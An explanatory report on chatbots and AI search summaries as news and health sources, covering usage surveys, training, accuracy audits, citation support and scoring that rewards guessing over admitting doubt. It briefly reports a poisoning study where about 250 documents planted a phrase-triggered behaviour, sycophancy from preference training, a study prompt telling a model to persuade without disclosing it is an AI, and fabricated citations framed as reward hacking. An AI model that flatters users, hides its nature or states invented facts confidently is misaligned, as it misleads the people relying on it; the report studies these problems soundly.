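# Designing AI information sources for accuracy, balance and prosocial outcomes

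## What is an AI information source, and what should it do well?

An AI information source is a chatbot, an AI search summary or a similar system that answers questions in its own words instead of listing pages. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar chatbots, and the best-known summary is the "AI Overview" that Google places above its search results. These systems all run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. People now ask them questions they once took to a search engine, a newspaper or a doctor.

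### How many people use them

The most detailed American figures come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 49% use chatbots. The most common purpose was searching for information (42% of all adults), followed by medical advice (20%) and news (13%). Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, asked about news slightly differently in August and found that 15% get it from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never do.

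Search summaries reach far more people because nobody has to seek them out. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy says some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. Americans probably encounter AI information sources most often as a paragraph above their search results.

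Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the 48 markets that Oxford's Reuters Institute surveys, according to its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Among the youngest adults, 17% use them for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use is also higher among people who already follow the news closely, which suggests that the public isn't abandoning journalism for chatbots. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

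More Americans use AI for health information than for news. In May, KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier and about the same as for social media (31%).

Political use is harder to measure. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that just 8% were doing so in October. But in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves more than four in ten who sometimes do. The difference in questions probably explains most of the gap. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a viral claim about housing is true may not consider that a search for election information.

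Only 9% of US adults are very or extremely confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). But much of the distrust comes from people who don't use chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

### From question to answer

Several parties shape a chatbot's answer to a question like "Does rent control lower rents?" before the first word appears. *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, describes the developers' part as "a form of editorial control" that users mostly can't see.

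Pretraining comes first. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well. On rent control, that text presumably includes journal articles, tenants' campaign pages, landlords' newsletters and many confident comments. The model learns which words tend to follow which, without any record of which writers were right. The developer chooses the text but other people wrote it, so their mistakes come with it. Some people may also plant harmful text deliberately. ALIA cites a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 specially written documents were enough to make a model behave in a particular way whenever it encountered a chosen phrase.

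A model that has only been pretrained might follow the rent question with an essay, a joke or five more questions. Preference training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters or users prefer. Typically, people score or compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The developer recruits the raters and writes their guidelines, but can't fully control their preferences. ALIA notes that raters tend to give higher scores to answers that confirm their own opinions, so a rater who is sure that rent control works may reward an answer for agreeing. This is one cause of sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice.

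To examine how much political slant training leaves in models, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on economic questions with the same structure as the rent control one. In their example, a market-minded economist expects a minimum wage rise to reduce hiring, while an intervention-minded one expects employment to hold up. The researchers collected 878 published findings that matched one camp's prediction but not the other's. They gave each model some background and asked for the direction of the effect. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence favoured the intervention side and 59.8% when it favoured the market side. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in that direction, and the gap remained when the researchers matched the questions for difficulty.

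Part of this result may have a less political explanation. In the full set, 58% of the findings favoured intervention, and the models' predictions split in almost the same proportion. An unsure forecaster who guesses the direction more common in the literature would also show a gap. Still, a user who asks about a single policy receives that guess without the reason for it.

Training for truth may not remove the slant either. Lee and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who traced political bias from pretraining text into models' later performance, and Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that optimising larger models for truthfulness amplified their left-leaning tendencies.

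The system prompt is the easiest place to intervene. It is a set of standing instructions, written by the company that runs the product (the operator), that the model reads before the user's question. Operators rarely show it to users, but researchers sometimes publish theirs. For its experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) used a page of plain English to instruct OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to persuade Americans of the consensus view among academic economists. The instructions were to use whatever tone and arguments would persuade best, to be truthful, and not to volunteer that it was an AI. This required no retraining, and a tenants' union or a landlords' association could write a similar prompt about rent control in a few minutes.

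In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up an alleged "genocide of white people" in South Africa. ALIA recounts that some observers suspected political bias because Musk had echoed the claim in public, while xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. People outside the company had little way to check.

Ordinary users face the same opacity in smaller ways. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who remembered ChatGPT refusing to discuss politics at all. In September 2026, ChatGPT compared candidates against criteria he chose and told him only that it shouldn't say how to vote. The change could have come from new instructions or new training, and Johnson had no way to tell which.

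In products with retrieval, the system turns the user's words into a search, collects some pages, adds extracts from them to the model's input, and bases its answer on them. This can correct outdated knowledge from pretraining or fill gaps in it, but it also gives more people influence over the answer. The search company ranks the pages. Publishers decide whether to let AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) read their articles, and *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that many have tried to keep them out. A lobby group, by contrast, has an incentive to keep its factsheet on rent control free and easy to find. The model may also weigh the pages badly. Nick Hagar, a Northwestern University researcher quoted by CJR, found that models don't really distinguish between sources by expertise or credibility.

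The user's wording also affects what the search finds, and a question that assumes a claim is true can lead to pages that support it. ALIA describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, based on a fabricated video about Ukrainians dying in the river Tisza while fleeing military service. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether up to 450 had died, Claude rejected the claim and pointed to reliable sources. When NewsGuard asked in which river up to 450 die every month, Claude accepted the premise and supported it with pages from Pravda, a pro-Russian disinformation network. Similarly, "Why does rent control push rents up?" may well return different pages from "Does rent control lower rents?", and the user would see only one of the two answers.

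The last step is the page layout. Designers decide where the answer sits, how many citations appear beside it and how prominent they are. Citations could in theory let readers catch every earlier error, but readers often don't use them that way. For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at the Center for News, Technology and Innovation observed regular chatbot users in the US and India. Most took the presence of sources as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them. One American reasoned that since "you can always double check if you want to", there was no need. Hagar heard something similar in 20 interviews, where participants trusted an answer because it cited CNN and they trusted CNN. Small interview studies can't show how common the habit is, but it exposes a weakness in the design. A citation is useful only if the cited page supports the sentence next to it, and readers can't tell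 whether it does by looking at the link.

### One answer, a list of links, or a feed

A traditional search for the rent question would return pages from a university, a newspaper, a tenants' union and a property lobby, and the titles alone would show that people disagree. Search ranking is no more transparent than a chatbot's training, but search users still choose what to read and whom to believe. A chatbot that composes an answer makes both choices for them, and they see the disagreement only if the answer includes it.

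Users seem to read less of the underlying material as a result. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found in browsing data from March 2025 that people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who didn't. This is a correlation, and it may arise because summaries appear more often for questions that a paragraph can answer.

In the Reuters Institute's survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These figures are easy to misread because only 9% of the respondents use chatbots for news. Among those users, about four in ten say they click through regularly. That is much more clicking than CNTI's researchers observed. People may overstate how often they click, or the two groups may differ.

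On a social media feed, a ranking system chooses what people see without their asking a question. Feeds are now the largest rival to chatbots as a news source. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), which covers the Reuters Institute's annual survey, reports that 54% of respondents use social and video networks for news, ahead of television (52%) and news sites and apps (51%). A post about rent control is public, with an author and often an angry reply underneath, so people can contradict it if it is false. A chatbot's answer has no author or replies, and its content can change with small changes in the question, so two neighbours could get different accounts of the same policy and never find out. But unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, and asking them is the most common thing people do with chatbots and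 news in the Reuters Institute's data (42% of users).

### Accuracy, balance and prosocial outcomes

One might want the answer about rent control to be accurate and balanced, and to have prosocial outcomes. An accurate answer makes claims that match the best available evidence and conveys how strong that evidence is. A balanced answer gives fair treatment to the serious positions on a question where informed people disagree. A prosocial outcome is an effect on users that benefits others or public life, such as fewer false beliefs, less hostility or more willingness to repair a conflict. Accuracy is a property of the text, but prosocial outcomes depend on what happens to people afterwards and can't be determined from the text alone.

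These goals can conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that good studies agreed that a rent cap lowers rents in the flats it covers but raises the average rent across the city. An accurate answer would report both effects, but in a city fighting over the policy, the second would sound like landlords' campaign material. An operator worried about appearing partisan could give the claim that average rents fall the same space and tone. That would be false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if the evidence for them were equally strong.

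If the user asks instead whether the city *should* have rent control, evidence can't settle how much the security of today's tenants should count against the prospects of people who haven't yet found a flat. A firm recommendation might contain no false sentence and still be unfair to half the people who have thought about the matter. It is also especially hard to train a model to answer such questions well, because, as ALIA observes, notions like truth and fairness are hard to translate into rules or learning objectives, above all on moral and political questions with no objectively correct answer.

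Now suppose the user is a tenant furious with a landlord who opposes the cap. Telling the tenant that both sides want the same thing and that rents will soon settle down might ease the quarrel, but it might also be untrue. Prosocial outcomes can also conflict with each other. Telling a campaigner that the cap raised other people's rents would correct a false belief, but it could easily make the campaigner angrier.

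The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a writer has a lot of freedom in how to order and emphasise true statements. The answer can begin with what sitting tenants gain, describe the landlord's worry in terms a landlord would recognise, and only then give the citywide figure. But an operator who wants to push the reader one way can use the same freedom, and a fact-checker going line by line would find no errors.

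## How accurate are the answers people get today?

An AI answer can fail in four ways: it can make a false statement, cite pages that don't support it, rely on a weak source or leave out important context. A Google AI Overview did all four in December 2025. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, researchers entered a trending search asking which of them had won, and the Overview named Paul. It left out the most important context, that the fight hadn't happened yet. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Overview cited several pages, but the only one that gave Paul the win was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

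These failures often occur separately. An answer can be true even if the page it cites doesn't cover the subject, and it can repeat a good page accurately but omit an important warning. Much of the disagreement between recent audits arises because the auditors counted different failures.

### Questions about the day's news

For 14 days in February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou of Stanford quizzed six chatbots on each day's BBC reporting (*Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI, 2026). Each day they asked 25 multiple-choice questions from each of six BBC services (US and Canada, Afrique, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). The 2,100 questions, which produced 12,600 answers, were mostly about details such as exact figures, names and places. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, xAI's Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The other three were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the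 older GPT-4o-mini, which came last.

Multiple choice makes the task easier because one of the options is always correct. When the researchers asked for free-form answers instead, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 points, which would take a score of 95% to just under 80%.

Most of the errors came from retrieval. In 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot failed to find a relevant enough page. In another 33%, it found a page on the same topic with different facts and answered from that. Chatbots that found the right page almost always gave the right answer.

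This also explains the weak results in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The models read Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. All the queries came from servers in the US, which may have made the problem worse.

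The ranking of the chatbots is less informative than it looks, because the BBC tries to keep AI companies from collecting its articles, and companies that comply are at a disadvantage in a test built on those articles. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did. Some of Grok's lead may come from xAI crawling more aggressively.

Suzgun and Zou then changed one fact in each US and Canada question over four days, for example by attributing something to the wrong person. The four leading models they tested had scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. According to the underlying paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise and invented an answer to fit it 64% of the time.

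Noticing a false premise didn't reliably lead to a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok flagged only 59% but still did best, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. People often misremember names and details, so the 95% figure is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy an ordinary user should expect.

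### Falsehoods that governments spread

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, along with four search engines, three of which regularly produce AI summaries. The test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used 15 false stories that Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources had deliberately spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard asked each system 30 questions, two per story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

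An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

To compare chatbots and AI summaries with search engines, NPR counted how often each failed to challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story. By that measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines and AI summaries failed more often, which is worrying because far more people see summaries than use chatbots. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

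The chatbots' advantage over search may be larger than the test suggests. A results page passed if it had one sound link, even though a real user might have clicked a false one. But 30 questions is a small sample, and Google objected that such queries are rare, which seems right. The test measures how well these systems handle deliberate deception, not how often users run into it.

Products can also differ a lot on the same story. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate test by NewsGuard, Copilot answered a question about the petition by citing AmigoNews, which belongs to a network of fake news sites. The French government's foreign interference watchdog says Chinese state media employees run the network.

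Chatbots may have improved at this. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, March 2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network a third of the time in a NewsGuard test. But NewsGuard used different questions in that test, so the two results don't show a reliable trend.

### Health questions and missing context

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, published in April 2026, reports on tests of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok conducted in February 2025. The researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that a layperson who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or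 come to harm.

The researchers chose subjects already prone to misinformation and wrote prompts to push the models towards bad advice, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The study is therefore better evidence of how chatbots fail when pushed towards bad advice than of how often they mislead patients.

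For a more recent study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), researchers entered 3,611 health questions into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions were realistic but unusually long. They came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' lists.

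How accurate the overviews look depends on which grade one reads:

- Where the list included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed.
- Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.
- Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness.

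Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and outright errors for the rest. Length explains some of the omissions, because the physicians wrote their lists with longer chatbot answers in mind, and an overview of under 300 words can't include everything. But in emergencies, where an omission would have been most dangerous, the overviews sent people to care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time.

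Even when an answer includes context, readers may not reach it. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer mentioned that official confirmation was lacking only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

### Citations that don't support the claim

The startup Oumi analysed Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* and found that 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with known answers. The Decoder reports that the analysis covered 4,326 searches.

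Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour* turned the 9% error rate into a count of errors by multiplying it by Google's five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Google told the *Times* that most of the examples were searches people wouldn't do. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on only 51.5% of a representative set of real queries.

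Two academic teams have also checked citations in AI Overviews, one of them in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The three results differ widely.

| Audit | Searches | What the auditors checked against | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Hard factual questions, early 2026 | The passages that Google's citations link to | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, March–April 2026 | The full text of all the pages the overview cites | 11% of claims |
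| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | The pages attached to the particular statement | 43% of cited statements |

The topic can't explain the spread, because two audits of the same product found shares of unsupported health claims that differed by a factor of eight. In the trending searches, the share was only about 5%. The audits used very different questions. Trending searches are usually a few words long, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. Agnoli and colleagues found less support as questions became more complex.

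The studies also applied different standards. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any page the overview cited, even if the page supported the claim only in broader terms. Oumi looked only at the linked passages, so a claim could fail even if the next paragraph supported it. Agnoli and colleagues used an automated checker that was stricter than people. It rated 53% of cited statements as unsupported. They corrected for its errors to reach the 43% estimate, which has an uncertainty range of 31% to 55%. A further 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

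Even the 11% may be too high, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect the text of social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have, the rate would fall to about 5%. Only 2.7 percentage points of the 11% were claims that a cited page directly contradicted. Most of the rest were claims that no collected page mentioned.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages advised this, so a reader couldn't check it from the links. Across all the health overviews, Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the citations supported an answer and how accurate it was. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. The model may write largely from what it learned in training and attach links afterwards, though the researchers couldn't confirm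 this.

### Are the sources weaker than in ordinary search?

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) collected 2.8 million AI and ordinary search results by running about 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, in up to 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary results.

This finding is weaker than it sounds. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and covered only about a fifth of the domains. The "low credibility" group also included sites with a medium rating.

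Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. Half of those links went to social media and other sites with user-written content, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. But few people read the whole page, and when the researchers compared the overviews with only the top three links, the links scored slightly higher (0.75 to 0.74).

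The other audits are consistent with this. For health, the top five ordinary search results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources on four of six quality measures. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search. AI Overviews probably give slightly worse sources to people who would have opened only the first few links and somewhat better sources to people who would have scrolled down.

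Aral and colleagues also measured variety. They converted each sentence or bullet point of an overview, and each snippet on a results page, into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between all pairs (one minus the cosine of the angle between them). Overviews were less varied than results pages on every topic. This held after the researchers ran both through the same paraphrasing program, so a uniform writing style doesn't explain the difference.

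Less variety isn't always a loss, however. Sentences that answer the same question naturally resemble each other, and a results page can score highly for variety by being off topic. For a search on rent control, the measure would count both a tenants' union page and an advert for flats as added variety.

The overviews' sources also change more from one search to the next than those in ordinary search results. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, 66% of the sources that appeared in either overview appeared in both, compared with 78% for ordinary search. Small edits to the query, such as adding a question mark, made the overviews' sources change even more, and the text tended to change when the sources did.

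### Scoring facts and sources separately

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events, using the versions available on 10 May 2026. The researchers, from the AI evaluation company Forum AI, scored facts, sources and neutrality separately. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards, and other specialists applied them to sample answers. The researchers then adjusted AI judges to match the specialists' verdicts.

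| Model | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims that were false | Source quality (0–100) | Answers judged neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 0.85% | 74.3 | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 3.07% | 78.8 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 4.30% | 81.5 | 82.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 3.62% | 73.7 | 70.1% |

Claude made the most false claims despite having the best sources, while GPT-5.5 made the fewest with mediocre sources. The error rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. About 4% of Claude's claims were false, but 41% of its answers failed, because each answer contained 17 checkable claims on average and a single false one was enough to fail it.

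The factual scores are the least certain. Specialists often disagreed about whether a claim was true. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 when they classified types of source. Many disputes were about how strict to be, such as whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" hold a certain view. The AI judge also tended to reject claims the specialists had accepted. It ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 was partly grading its own answers. The judge could search the web, which should help, but it may still have missed errors it would have made itself.

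The source scores depend on the type of source, such as a scholarly paper or a commercial page, and on whether a state controls the outlet. The companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an AI judge needs the experts. A judge that Claude built without their standards did little better than chance at spotting bad sources, while the expert-guided judge came close to the specialists' verdicts. Its scores for whole answers still differed from the specialists' by 12.8 points on average, more than the gap between Claude and Grok. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random errors, but not a consistent bias for or against one model's habits.

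### Have newer models fixed these problems?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since *NewsBench*, and the versions in the February news audit were already out of date by then. Aral and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and Grossman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash that December. The September health audit is the most recent of these, but Google changes its overviews constantly. NPR's test led Microsoft to stop producing summaries for the queries that NPR reported as failures.

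Newer models may be more accurate overall even as some kinds of failure become more common. Oumi tested the overviews when they ran on Gemini 2 and again after Google switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose. But The Decoder reports that the share of those correct answers that users couldn't verify from the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%.

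## How can scoring and training reward a model for being right and for admitting doubt?

In November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, including the name of an investment fund, and none said it didn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to introduce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. The four researchers, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that developers' tests then reward models for guessing.

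### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained no mistakes. They do this by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is true.

Take all the plausible statements a model might write and sort them into valid ones (V) and errors (E). Then make up a quiz. Half of its items are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as "judged valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links mistakes on the quiz to falsehoods in the model's own writing:

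share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of quiz items misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

The 2 appears for both kinds of statement that the model can misplace. An error wrongly placed above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. Valid statements wrongly placed below the cut-off make up half as much of the quiz as of the training text. A well-trained model writes statements from below the cut-off about as often as the training text does, but it gives each one a low probability, so if errors far outnumber valid statements, most of what it writes from there is false.

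The two correction terms are usually small for the facts people worry about. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The other term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that misjudged 15% of the statements in a birthday quiz would therefore get at least about 29% of birthdays wrong.

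Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who reasoned that if many things in a sample turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The bound is approximate because it includes corrections, one of which shrinks as the training set grows. It can't be raised much, because the researchers describe a method whose error rate comes close to it.

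Chatbots also make errors about facts that aren't rare. They are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though real ones usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In their extreme example, a model that uses only the previous two words can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time across the "she" and "he" versions.

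These theorems describe a model straight after pretraining, before developers have tried to fix it, so they don't show that chatbots must hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model can avoid an error by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would match its training text very badly, and δ would be large.

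People sometimes summarise the theory as "calibrated models must hallucinate", which can confuse readers because δ is a weak measure of calibration. In that summary, "calibrated" means that the model's output matches its training text. The rest of this section uses calibration in its more useful sense, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

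Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model's beliefs.

Researchers compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the 4,326-question test that Oumi also used on AI Overviews. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher. When the researchers told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%.

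Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting doubt. Even WildBench's grading guide could score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose their data, their training methods and the models they release, so tests that reward guessing can make models more likely to guess in ordinary use.

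It is less clear how much of the problem this explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and argues that incentives can change only the style of a model's output, because the architecture must always produce another piece of text. But "I don't know" is also a piece of text, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The objection is right that rewarding abstention helps only if something inside the model tracks whether its answer is likely to be correct.

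### Putting a price on errors

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects p − L(1 − p) from giving it. That is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). So if a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the penalty has to be

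L = t/(1 − t)

Abstaining always scores 0. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. If a model is 60% sure, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6. The table shows how the expected score for answering changes with the penalty.

| Chance of being right | Plain accuracy | t = 0.5 (L = 1) | t = 0.75 (L = 3) | t = 0.9 (L = 9) |
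|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but inventing the safe load of a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open-rubric evaluation, in which the test tells the model how it scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A good model would guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty and avoid guessing when the penalty is high.

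To see what difference this makes, they ran SimpleQA on four leading models and tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows each model's average score without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated |
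|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, a developer who adopted the check would drop in the rankings. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check helped every model at every penalty. But much of the benefit comes from the penalty itself, since with a penalty of L = 1 the check helped whether or not the prompt mentioned the rule. The gain in accuracy also comes from a slightly different procedure, because when errors carried no penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

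Stating the rule also helped without the check. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, presumably because it had been abstaining on questions it could sometimes get right. But the models still guessed too much. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

In all but one case in the SimpleQA study, models abstained more as the threshold rose. But *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

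The clearest evidence comes from much smaller models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The increase does not appear to come from following the scoring rule, because with the instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the instruction, a higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

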